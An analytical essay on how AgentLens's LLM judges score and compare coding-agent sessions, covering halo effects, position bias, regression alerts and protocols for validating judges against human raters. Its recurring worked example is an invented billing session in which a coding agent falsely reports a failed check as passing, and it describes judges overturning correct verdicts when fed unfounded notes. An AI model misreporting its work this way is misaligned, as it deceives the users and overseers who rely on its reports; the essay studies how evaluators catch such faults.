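After the division, every agent's six scores add up to exactly 6. An agent that gets a larger share of its total from one score must get a smaller share from the others, which forces the correlations downward. The size of this effect is easy to work out. A constant sum has a variance of zero, and the variance of a sum of six scores is the six separate variances plus 30 covariances, counting each pair in both orders. If every score has variance *v* and the average covariance is *c*, then

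6*v* + 30*c* = 0, so *c* = −*v*/5

and the average correlation is −0.2, whatever the scores measure. With unequal variances the figure can differ somewhat. The 15 correlations that Podivilov and colleagues report after the division average about −0.16.

Suppose a judge forms one impression of each agent and records it as five scores, each with a small random error. Before the division, the scores would correlate strongly. Dividing by the index would remove most of the shared impression and leave mainly the errors, and the constant sum would push the correlations between those errors below zero. The resulting table would look much like the published one, even though the five scores carried no more information than a single score.

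The most striking correlation after the division is −0.74, between the formal pass rate and Pleasantness. Podivilov and colleagues read this as a trade-off, in which some systems earn more of their total from formal passes and others from pleasant interaction. But it is at least partly the general quality effect that the division was meant to remove. Dividing by the index removes that effect only if each score rises in proportion to the index, and these two don't. From Opus 4.7 at the top to Mimo V2.5 Pro near the bottom, Pleasantness drops from 92 to 36, while the formal pass rate drops only from 81.2 to 62.5. Weak agents therefore get a larger share of their total from formal passes, and a smaller share from Pleasantness, than strong agents do.

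There is better evidence that the judge distinguishes EndResult from ToolCalls. Their raw correlation, 0.68, is the lowest among the judge scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored much higher on ToolCalls in Explyt's harness but higher on EndResult in Claude Code (80 against 66). A judge scoring from a single overall impression would be unlikely to produce such opposite results. It is more doubtful that the judge distinguishes Pitfalls from Pleasantness, since nothing in the published data shows that it does.

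AgentLens uses a separate prompt for each dimension, which should also limit the halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion for the same answer can change with the other criteria it scores at the same time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges assess one criterion at a time by default, and cites research on halo effects as the reason.

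Sunkavalli tested this remedy on the essays with six inexpensive models. The study measured halo as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after a statistical model removed the effects of essay quality and the judge's general severity. The median correlation was 0.31 when the judge scored every sub-skill in one reply and 0.16 when each sub-skill had a separate request, with five of the six judges improving. Separate prompts therefore appear to reduce halo but not eliminate it. It makes sense that some would remain in AgentLens too, since the judge reads the same confident final message in all five reviews.

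Model judges may show no more halo than people do. Sunkavalli first found more halo in the models than in trained raters, then less when both marked the same essays under the same scheme, and leaves the question open. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) had two models score summaries on four criteria, and measured how closely the scores for each pair of criteria agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. A value near 1 would mean that a judge scored both criteria almost identically. The two models averaged 0.10 and 0.06, close to the experts' figure and far below the crowd workers', although the models grouped the criteria differently from the experts.

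A researcher could easily run a direct test on AgentLens's stored trajectories by replacing a session's honest final message with a false one and sending both versions to all five judges. The Pleasantness and Pitfalls scores should fall. If the ToolCalls score also fell, the cause would have to be the judge's general impression of the session, because the tool calls would be identical in both versions.

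### When the text corrected the number

The text of a written review is useful as well as the score. Podivilov and colleagues describe two incidents where the score was misleading and the text helped the developers see why.

Kimi K2.6 is last on the leaderboard with an index of 28.1, far below the next agent at 45.1, but the team marked this result as unreliable. The ToolCalls report shows that 20 of Kimi's 21 reviewed sessions contained malformed tool calls, 17 of them with the same extra layer of brackets around the arguments. In 20 of the sessions, some calls worked once the arguments had the right form. The team concluded that the fault lay in how OpenRouter processed the model's tool calls, and it left Kimi out of its comparison with public benchmarks.

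The judge identified the pattern here, but the explanation came from the developers. The judge's report called the problem "contract confusion" and criticised the agent's repeated attempts, without blaming OpenRouter. A reader who trusted the review completely would still have blamed the agent, though for a more specific reason. The counts should also be treated with some caution, because a model produced them by summarising model-written reviews.

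The other incident came from one of Explyt's weekly test runs. The harness let the agent make several tool calls at once, and a timing fault in that code could crash the session. The agent's final answers showed little sign of the problem, but the judge's side-by-side report on Pitfalls mentioned a `ConcurrentModificationException`, Java's name for this kind of error. The developers then traced the crash to the harness.

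The score wrongly favoured the run that crashed, by 0.152 on a scale from −1 to 1, because that run had done better in most other respects. A developer looking only at the number would have seen a possible improvement. The crash takes up only part of one sentence in the written report, which is several paragraphs long.

Both incidents show that a review can lead people to a fault they can then confirm, but not how often this happens. Explyt chose two successes and doesn't say how many reviews sent a developer looking for a fault that wasn't there, or missed a real one. A simpler tool might also have found the crash, since AgentLens records abnormal endings separately and a text search would find the error's name. But the review found it without anyone having to think of searching for it. To measure how often reviews are right, people have to check a fair sample of them.

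### Comparison with public benchmarks

Explyt also compared its ranking with results from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. The comparison covers 11 evaluations and 11 models. It uses rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The index correlates most closely with APEX-Agents-AA, an evaluation of agents, at 0.82. Its lowest correlations are with τ²-Bench Telecom, another agent test, at −0.25, and IFBench, an instruction-following test, at −0.41. Podivilov and colleagues conclude that their index measures a kind of quality that no single public benchmark captures. They attribute the higher ranks of Mimo V2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's combined index to pressure to do well on academic-style tests, and they think Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 are better at long programming sessions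 than that index suggests.

The samples are too small to support much of this. The 0.82 comes from seven models, and by a standard approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.97. For IFBench the range is roughly −0.8 to 0.3, which includes zero. The size of the rank differences is also uncertain. Podivilov and colleagues put Mimo higher on the combined index by 4.9 places and Gemini by 3.8, while Explyt's introduction gives six places for both.

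The IFBench result deserves more attention because one of AgentLens's six components, InstructionCompliance, is supposed to measure instruction following. IFBench and AgentLens may test different skills, since AgentLens's users ask for a long series of steps and pauses during real work. But an unreliable InstructionCompliance judge could also contribute to the result. Comparing the InstructionCompliance score alone with IFBench would be more informative than comparing the whole index.

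These correlations are not evidence that the judge agrees with people, because no person rated an AgentLens session for the comparison. A high correlation could arise because capable models tend to do well everywhere, and a low one could mean that AgentLens measures something new or that its judge is wrong. The correlations also compare whole models, whereas a review describes one session. A judge could rank all 11 models correctly and still produce a review that wrongly describes the billing agent as honest about its checks.

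## Pairwise comparisons: how two trajectories are weighed against each other

Two written reviews may not show a developer whether a change improved a coding agent, because sessions of quite different quality can both score 0.5. AgentLens therefore also has a judge directly compare two trajectories on the same task, one dimension at a time. Explyt uses these comparisons to explain differences between models and to find regressions, which are changes that make the agent worse.

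### Why compare two runs directly

Ties are common even on finer scales. *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of how well judges assess a chatbot's use of personal information, has 403 pairs of responses, each with one right response and one that contains a known error. Five judges first scored each response on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored the right response higher in 63.0% of pairs and gave both responses the same score in 35.9%. When they saw both responses and had to choose, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time.

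*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates how reliable a single judge could become with unlimited test questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The limit was 0.623 with a general scoring rubric, 0.798 with the scoring prompt from MT-Bench, and 0.986 with direct comparisons in both orders.

A judge that has to pick a winner will pick one even when the two trajectories are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two sets of answers separately, and the scores did not differ significantly between the sets. The same models still chose winners when they compared answers directly, and their choices were often unstable where the scores were closest. AgentLens lowers this risk by allowing ties. Direct comparison may also strengthen a judge's preference for its own output.

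A pairwise comparison doesn't show how good either trajectory is. Two agents that wreck the repository in the same way should tie, and so should two flawless ones. It also doesn't show the size of the gap between trajectories. When judges in *RankJudge* (2026) scored conversations separately from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro put more than 4 points between good and flawed ones, while the three weakest judges put less than 1 point between them. A verdict of "the first is better" would hide that difference. AgentLens keeps separate scores for its leaderboard.

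To rank many agents from pairwise results, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each agent *i* an ability score θ*ᵢ*, and the chance that one agent beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − θ*ⱼ*))

Equal scores give each agent a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger agent a 73% chance. A program finds the scores that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, so a win over a strong agent counts for more than a win over a weak one. This helps when voters have compared only some of the possible pairs. *DSArena* (2026) has data of this kind. Users see two analyses of their own data without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes feed a leaderboard. The basic model ignores the margin of each win and can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B,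 B beats C and C beats A. AgentLens doesn't need the model for its comparison reports because each covers only two agents.

### What the judge reads and writes

The pairwise prompt contains both transcripts, followed by a written review of each agent on the dimension being compared. These reviews are the main evidence. The judge may consult the transcripts only for general context or to verify a specific point in a review, such as an error message. It may not add aspects that the reviews lack or revise their assessments. According to Podivilov and colleagues, this bases the comparison on the same evidence for both agents and reduces the influence of the order in which the agents appear.

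The judge writes two to five sentences and up to six lines of evidence, each with an aspect, a winner, a severity and a short quotation. Unlike in the written reviews, severity here measures the gap between the agents, so it is low if both of them break the repository.

The comparison ends with a whole-number score from −5 to 5. A negative score means Agent 1 did better, a positive score means Agent 2 did better, and 0 is a tie. The averages in Explyt's published reports run from −1 to 1 and match the mean of these scores divided by 5.

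### Working through the Pitfalls formula

For Pitfalls, the judge has to calculate the score. It first adds up each agent's faults with the points from the written review (1, 3 or 7, doubled for repeats). It then subtracts Agent 1's total from Agent 2's and looks up the size of the difference, ignoring its sign:

| Size of the difference | 0–3 | 4–6 | 7–10 | 11–15 | 16–22 | 23 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
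| Magnitude of the score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The points count faults, so the score has the opposite sign from the difference. If Agent 2 has more faults, the difference is positive, but Agent 1 did better, so the score must be negative.

In this example, Agent 1 is the agent from the invented billing session, with 13 points for the false report and the repeated edit. Agent 2 made the same fix in a single edit and reported the failed check honestly, but first ran the tests of the wrong module, a medium fault worth 3 points. The difference is 3 − 13 = −10. The table gives a magnitude of 2, and the sign rule makes the score +2, in favour of Agent 2. If the agents swap positions and their totals stay the same, the difference becomes +10 and the score −2.

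The judge still has discretion over severity under the fixed table. As the previous section showed, other defensible labels would give the billing session 9 or 5 points. Agent 2 would then win by only 1 point, or the two would tie.

The two worked examples in the prompt don't fit the table well. In the first, an agent reads the wrong file path and makes a needless search. These two low-severity faults are worth 2 points, which is a tie in the table, but the example gives a magnitude of 1. In the second, one agent loses on one high-severity aspect and two medium ones, and the other loses on one medium aspect. Those labels would give totals of 13 and 3, as in the billing comparison, for a magnitude of 2 in the table, but the example gives 3. The labels describe gaps between agents, so they don't convert exactly into points. Still, a judge that learns from the examples will give slightly larger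 scores than one that follows the table.

A judge could also get around the formula by forming an impression first and then choosing labels that support it. The prompt forbids the use of any "overall impression", but doing this would still satisfy its instruction to "adjust the pitfall list and totals until they match" if the judge's text points to a different result.

### Testing for position bias

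Position bias is a change of verdict caused only by the order in which the judge sees two candidates. When *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges without allowing ties, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* puts the bias from an unbalanced order at 1.23 times the median difference an evaluation is trying to detect.

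Judges also differ in how strongly they favour a position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs, choosing the second summary in 68 and the first in 38. One judge's position bias is therefore weak evidence of its replacement's.

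The AgentLens prompt requires the judge to ignore the order, but that doesn't guarantee that it will. Podivilov and colleagues checked by running the same comparisons in both orders. Let *s*(A,B) be the average score with A as Agent 1 and B as Agent 2. Suppose the judge sees an advantage *d* for B over A, and also adds a bonus *b* for whichever agent comes second. Then

*s*(A,B) = *d* + *b*

*s*(B,A) = −*d* + *b*

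Half the difference between the two scores isolates *d*, and half their sum isolates *b*:

effect = (*s*(A,B) − *s*(B,A)) / 2 = *d*

residual = (*s*(A,B) + *s*(B,A)) / 2 = *b*

The team applied this test to two runs of GLM-5.1 and to a deliberately unequal pair, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with its thinking off. For GLM-5.1 on EndResult, the two averages were 0.19 and −0.21. The effect is 0.40 / 2 = 0.20, and the residual is −0.02 / 2 = −0.01. In the second pair, Opus is agent A, so a negative effect means Opus did better.

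| Dimension | GLM-5.1 against itself: effect | Residual | Opus 4.7 against Haiku 4.5: effect | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndResult | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| InstructionCompliance | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| Pitfalls | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Pleasantness | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.51 | 0.01 |
| ToolCalls | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.44 | −0.03 |

No residual is larger than 0.04, so the order barely moved the averages, but individual verdicts could still be unstable. If the judge favoured the agent shown second on half the tasks and the agent shown first on the other half, the residual would be zero even though every verdict depended on the order. The summaries study avoids this problem by separately counting pairs where the winner reverses, pairs where only one order gives a tie, and pairs where the verdict stays the same. Explyt could publish the same counts from its existing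 data. With results from many pairs of agents, a researcher could also add a term for presentation order to the Bradley-Terry model, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to 1977.

The table shows an effect of 0.20 for GLM-5.1 on EndResult, even though the model is the same on both sides. That is more than half the size of the gap between Opus and a weakened Haiku. The judge may well have been right that one run ended better than the other, since GLM-5.1's results vary a lot from run to run. Swapping the order can't remove that variation, because the judge reads the same two sets of trajectories both times. Only new runs can show whether one version of an agent is reliably better.

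Another possible explanation is that one of the two runs used the OpenRouter version of GLM-5.1 instead of the self-hosted one, which Podivilov and colleagues don't specify. However, the leaderboard gap between those versions was largest on Pleasantness, and the effect here is only 0.02 on that measure, which fits two runs of the same version better.

### From comparisons to regression alerts

Explyt's testing pipeline compares each new run of its assistant with an earlier one, called the anchor, and notifies the maintainers if it finds a likely regression. For each dimension, the report gives the average pairwise score and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two versions were equal.

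The published example compares two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro (Agent 1) and V4 Flash (Agent 2), across all 32 pairings of scenario and simulated user.

| Dimension | Average score | Better agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EndResult | 0.1375 | Flash | 0.117 |
| InstructionCompliance | −0.0187 | Pro | 0.855 |
| Pitfalls | −0.125 | Pro | 0.109 |
| Pleasantness | −0.0875 | Pro | 0.317 |
| ToolCalls | −0.0125 | Pro | 0.920 |

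None of these differences is significant at the usual 5% level, and the report's "alert" flag is off for all five dimensions. A second flag, "judge alert", is on for all five, including one with a p-value of 0.920. The example in Explyt's introduction, which compares Haiku 4.5 in two harnesses, has the same pattern. "Alert" is on only for Pitfalls, where the p-value is 0.038, while "judge alert" is on for four of the five dimensions, with p-values as high as 0.862.

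Explyt doesn't define the flags. Most likely, "alert" depends on the p-value and "judge alert" depends on something in the text of the comparisons, such as a severe fault in one session. A flag that is on in nine cases out of ten may help a developer find sessions worth reading, but it is very weak evidence of a regression.

Podivilov and colleagues misread the DeepSeek comparison, unless they relied on a different set of runs. They describe Pro's advantage in InstructionCompliance as "statistically significant" and say it was careful to wait at required steps and keep to the message format. But the published average amounts to a net lead of 3 points out of a possible 160 (p = 0.855), and according to the judge's text in the same report, Flash did better on both steps and format. The firm differences are in cost and speed. Flash cost $9.13 and took 10,973 seconds, while Pro cost $21.20 and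 took 18,987 seconds.

Even the stricter flag will sometimes be wrong. If two versions are equal and the five dimensions are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The dimensions are correlated, so the true figure is probably lower, but a team that runs the comparison every night should still expect regular false alarms. The GLM-5.1 result might have been a false alarm. The EndResult figures in Explyt's two reports imply a standard error of about 0.09. If the GLM-5.1 comparison had a similar standard error, an effect of 0.20 would have a p-value near 0.02 and would trigger an alert even though the model had not changed.

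*UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents talk to simulated users, makes these comparisons more carefully. It runs eleven agents on the same 72 tasks and compares each pair with a permutation test. The test randomly reverses the signs of the task-by-task differences many times to see how often chance alone gives an average difference as large as the observed one. Eleven agents make 55 pairs, so *UserSWE* also applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences to 5%. A nightly pipeline could apply the same correction across its five dimensions.

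A stricter threshold could miss real faults. In the weekly run where a timing fault in the harness crashed a session, the Pitfalls comparison raised a "warning" and a "judge alert" with a p-value of 0.089. Explyt could reasonably keep using sensitive flags to decide which sessions to read, but require repeated runs before concluding that a version is worse.

### The comparison is not a second opinion

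The main objection to this design is that mistakes in the earlier reviews carry over into the comparison. Suppose the Pitfalls review of the billing session missed the agent's false report. The session's total would fall from 13 to 6, its difference from the rival would shrink to 3, and the comparison would become a tie. The pairwise judge has the full transcript and might find the false report there, but the prompt does not allow it to add a new aspect.

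The order-swap test can't detect such an error. The faulty review stays with its agent when the positions are swapped, so the mistake changes the effect but not the residual. If the judge relied heavily on the reviews, we would expect small residuals whether or not the reviews were right. For the same reason, a pairwise result that matches the separate scores only weakly confirms them.

Podivilov and colleagues let the judge check the reviews against the transcripts. How much protection this gives depends on whether a judge will contradict an earlier assessment when the evidence is against it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The study covered four judge models and five datasets, with about 980 trajectories per judge, and used programs to determine the correct verdicts.

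Each judge assessed every trajectory three times without any hint, and its majority answer served as its normal verdict. It then assessed the trajectory three more times with a note claiming, without evidence, that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached the opposite conclusion. Brown and colleagues counted how many correct verdicts became wrong.

With the notes added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 78 of its 731 correct verdicts (11%), and Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge without the notes, lost 287 of 747 (38%). The loss rates of the two open-weight judges, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, were between those two. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the session overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

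One task required an agent to sort files into new folders, and the agent succeeded. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all the files were in the new structure and passed the run. With a note claiming failure, the judge again confirmed that all 21 files had moved, and called the placements "debatable" but "mostly reasonable". But it weighed this evidence differently, marking the sorting requirement as unmet and rating the task 45% complete. Brown and colleagues classified 67% of Claude Sonnet's wrong reversals and 75% of Claude Opus's as cases like this one, in which the judge reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

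This suggests that a bad review may still distort the AgentLens comparison even though the judge has access to the transcript. Invented faults may do more harm than missed ones, since on four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success did. The wording of the prompt could matter too. In a separate experiment with Sonnet 4.6, when the notes asserted faults, the judge marked 46% to 65% of the error categories it had previously left unmarked. When the notes were worded as requests to check for faults, it marked 22% to 24%. The AgentLens reviews assert faults, and the pairwise prompt then instructs the judge not to revise them.

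The effect may be much larger or smaller in AgentLens. Brown and colleagues studied verdicts on single runs and did not test GPT-5.4. Their notes always contradicted the judge's normal verdict, whereas AgentLens reviews quote evidence and may well be right, and both agents in a comparison have one. The effect also depends on the source of the claim. In the experiment on error categories, a claim from an earlier model judge moved Sonnet about half as much as one from a domain expert (38% against 80%).

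Telling the judge to distrust earlier verdicts only partly solves the problem. For Sonnet, adding one line to this effect cut the rate of harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the rate at which notes corrected a wrong verdict from 30% to 12%. In AgentLens, such a line would make the written reviews less useful.

Explyt could measure the problem on its own data by planting a false fault in some reviews and counting how often the pairwise judge repeats it. It could also run a sample of comparisons using only the transcripts, preferably with a different judge model, and have a person read the sessions where the two methods disagree.

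## Designing a test against human raters

Podivilov and colleagues briefly mention informal trials at Explyt in which people compared pairs of sessions. A larger version of these trials would test only the pairwise comparisons. The leaderboard depends on the written reviews, so a full study would also have people score single sessions and check the claims in the reviews.

Explyt could largely copy the protocol that a team at Apple used to test the judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone apps. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes a session only if the agent meets five criteria, which include completing the task and causing no side effects. To test it, the team drew 100 trajectories at random, 20 from each of five agent setups. Three experts in tool-using agents each labelled all 100 as pass or fail, independently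 and without seeing the judge's verdicts. They worked from the judge's instructions, the criteria for completing each task, and a list of changes in the apps' databases. The team used the majority label for each trajectory as the standard for the judge.

### Choosing the runs

The sample should cover several agents, easy and hard tasks, and enough failures to show whether the judge can recognise them. Ma and colleagues drew trajectories at random and still got a good balance of passes and failures because their tasks were hard. The experts passed only 44 of the 100 trajectories. A random draw from the AgentLens sessions of Claude Opus 4.7, whose average EndResult score is 94, would contain few bad results, so a judge that scored everything highly could agree with people on nearly every session.

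*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are clear defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so if the judge missed one, its measured detection rate would fall by 50 percentage points. Stratified sampling avoids this by setting in advance how many items to draw from each group.

Results from such a sample need reweighting before they describe ordinary use. Suppose a judge flags 32 of the 40 defects, 10 of the 40 borderline items and 2 of the 40 routine ones, and only the defects should be flagged. In the sample, 32 of its 44 flags (73%) are correct. At the same rates, the judge would produce 16 correct flags and 55 false ones on the original 1,000 items, so only 23% would be correct.

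The team has to form these groups before anyone has labelled the runs. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of agents that work together, formed them from the judge's own labels, so that both possible verdicts appeared on every dimension. Explyt could combine the judge's scores with the formal results. Either way, the sample must include sessions the judge rated highly, since it may have missed problems in them.

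The test sessions must also be separate from those used to write the judge's prompt. A developer usually adjusts a prompt until it works on some examples, so good results on those examples are little evidence that it works on others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that related tasks should be kept together, either all in the tuning set or all in the test set. Explyt would therefore have to split its sessions by scenario, perhaps using six of the 16 scenarios for tuning and ten for the test.

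Ma and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over two other commercial models partly because it agreed best with the experts, then reported its agreement on the same 100 trajectories. This probably inflated the reported agreement only slightly, since they compared just three models, but a fresh sample would have removed the bias.

### Preparing the raters

Raters must be able to read the code. A rater who can't may believe the agent's confident last message, which is one of the mistakes the study should detect in the judge.

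Human raters also need a lot of time. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours to annotate one SWE-bench trajectory. At that rate, three raters who each annotated the same 100 sessions would need 600 hours in total.

Some teams save time by giving each rater different sessions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, validated its judge with two people who each labelled a separate set of 50 trajectories. If a rater disagreed with the judge, no second rater's label could show which of them was unusual. As a compromise, Pisupati and colleagues had three raters label the same 15 trajectories and then divided up the rest. For a test set of about 100 sessions, full overlap is worth the extra labelling, because a majority vote also removes some of the individual raters' mistakes.

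Before the test, the raters should practise on sessions outside it and discuss their disagreements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends having experts define the categories precisely enough for two people to apply them independently, then revising the definitions and trying again on new items. AgentLens would need this step because its Pitfalls prompt has no cut-offs between scores, so raters could find identical faults and still score them differently.

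The raters should see exactly what the judge saw, because otherwise a disagreement may come from different evidence. For AgentLens, that means giving them the judge's shortened transcript and session summary, without the verifier results. But in the study by Pisupati and colleagues, the judges assessed each step without seeing what came later, while the raters saw the whole session, so a rater with hindsight could reject a criticism that had been reasonable at the time.

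If the raters see the same evidence as the judge, and Explyt's software cuts the passage that contains a fault, both the raters and the judge will miss it and the study will count this as agreement. A few extra raters with the full log and a working copy of the repository could show how often this happens.

The raters should not know the judge's verdict or which agent's work they are rating. Ma and colleagues report hiding the verdicts but don't mention hiding the agents' identities. The experts in *The Collaboration Tax* did not see the model's name, the session's score or the judge's label. Even with names deleted, a rater may still recognise a coding agent's harness from its tool names, so the organisers should replace those.

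### What to compare

A judge and a rater can agree about several different things, and each supports a different use of the judge.

| What they compare | Example from the invented billing session | What agreement would support |
|---|---|---|
| A label on one action | Is this edit call a retry? | Counting how often agents retry |
| A criterion | Did the agent leave the test files alone? | Relying on the judge for that rule |
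| A score | Does its tool use deserve 0, 0.5 or 1? | Using scores for single sessions |
| A preference between two runs | Did this agent or its rival communicate better? | Using pairwise comparisons to find regressions |
| A ranking of agents | Which agent is best across all tasks? | Trusting the order of the leaderboard |

A judge that agrees with humans on one kind of label may not agree with them on another. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 94% agreement across 15,610 labels, which the annotators and the judge chose from the same lists. All but 50 of those labels describe single actions. The other 50 identify the stage at which a session failed, which is harder to judge, but they are too few to have much effect on the overall agreement rate.

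In the MM-ToolSandBox study, the experts gave one overall verdict on each agent, although the judge had assessed five criteria. The judge therefore counted as agreeing with an expert when both failed a session, even if the judge's reason was wrong. The four annotators for *iOSWorld* (2026), another phone benchmark, graded every criterion as well as the whole task. They disagreed with the judge on 148 criteria, and the judge was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. A developer can use these counts to decide whether to make the judge stricter or more lenient.

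### Measuring agreement on single verdicts

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a judge and a human rater each read 100 runs and flag those with a serious fault:

| | Judge clears | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater clears** | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| **Rater flags** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
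| **Total** | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The judge and the rater agree on 88 + 2 = 90 runs, or 90%. But a judge that cleared every run without reading it would agree with this rater on 93% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement we would expect if both raters kept their overall rates but assigned verdicts at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

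Both clear 93% of runs and flag 7%, so

*p*ₑ = 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.870

κ = (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The judge that clears everything gets 0. If the rater also cleared everything, kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Kappa depends on how common the faults are. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a similar table with 85 items cleared by both raters and 5 in each of the other cells. Agreement is again 90%, but kappa is 0.44. A study should therefore publish all four counts. The counts in the table above show that the judge caught only two of the seven runs the rater flagged, which is easier to interpret than agreement or kappa.

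Ma and colleagues encountered this problem with a second judge, which checks whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. It agreed with a human rater on 77 of 100 sessions, which they call high raw agreement, but kappa was only 0.142. They attribute the low kappa to the rarity of bad user behaviour, which is partly right, but the judge also failed only 4 of the 10 sessions that the rater failed, and 17 that the rater passed. Passing every session would have given 90% agreement. Only one person labelled these sessions, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from errors by the judge.

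Kappa is also unstable when there are few faults. If the rater in our table changed one verdict and flagged a run that only the judge had flagged, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.35. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns of the same problem in samples of 100 texts, and describes four sets of human labels with raw agreement above 85% but chance-corrected agreement below 0.45.

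That study used Krippendorff's alpha, which is more flexible than kappa. As *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains, it works for any number of raters, for missing ratings and for ordered scales. Its formula uses disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average difference between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average difference between any two ratings drawn from the whole set. For simple labels, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The table contains 200 ratings, of which 14 are flags and 186 are not. The raters differ on 10 of 100 runs, so *D*ₒ = 0.10. The chance that two ratings drawn at random differ is

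*D*ₑ = (2 × 14 × 186) / (200 × 199) = 0.131

This makes α = 1 − 0.10 / 0.131 = 0.24, almost the same as kappa.

The two measures differ more when raters give scores. Basic kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 0.5 as just as serious as one between 0 and 1. With alpha, a researcher can use the squared difference between scores, which makes the larger disagreement count four times as much. This suits the three-point scale in AgentLens, if we accept that "tolerable" lies halfway between "miserable" and "actually good".

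An ordinary correlation can't replace these measures, because it ignores a constant difference in standards. If a judge gave 0 wherever people gave 0.5, and 0.5 wherever they gave 1, the correlation would be perfect although the judge never matched the human score. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a test based on kappa.

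### When rankings agree but verdicts don't

Suppose a judge and a human rater each read ten runs by three agents and decide which runs pass.

| Agent | Passed by the rater | Passed by the judge | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| C | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The LLM and human verdicts produce identical agent rankings and pass rates. But they match on only 14 of 30 runs (47%), slightly less than the 52% expected by chance, so kappa is −0.11. A developer could use this judge to rank these agents, but it would be useless for identifying which sessions went wrong.

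Researchers compare rankings using a rank correlation. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order (*C*) and those they put in opposite orders (*D*). For *n* agents without ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

Spearman's rho uses *d*, the difference between an agent's positions in the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Both equal 1 for the three agents above. Real judges can also rank systems much as people do while often disagreeing with them on single verdicts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on about 4,000 contests between nine systems. The median kappa for single verdicts was 0.217. Without the judge that agreed least with people, the median tau was 0.778, which means 4 of the 36 pairs of systems were in a different order.

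A high rank correlation is also easier to get when the agents differ greatly, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out for search systems. Almost any judge could rank Claude Opus 4.7 above the weakest agents on the AgentLens leaderboard. Explyt's nightly tests compare two versions of the same assistant, which are much harder to tell apart, so a validation study should report results for closely matched pairs separately.

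A ranking of a few agents also can't show whether the judge's mistakes are random or systematic. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many runs, but a consistent bias towards one agent does not. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* found that every judge's tau was compatible with random errors, but notes that nine systems are too few to rule out systematic ones.

### Checking the text of a review

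A score can be right even when the review behind it is wrong. Suppose the judge gives the billing session 0.5 for Pitfalls, citing the repeated edit and a failure to run the tests. Careful readers also give it 0.5, but they cite the repeated edit and the false report to the user. The scores match, even though the judge invented one fault and missed another. A developer who relied on this review would look for a testing problem that doesn't exist.

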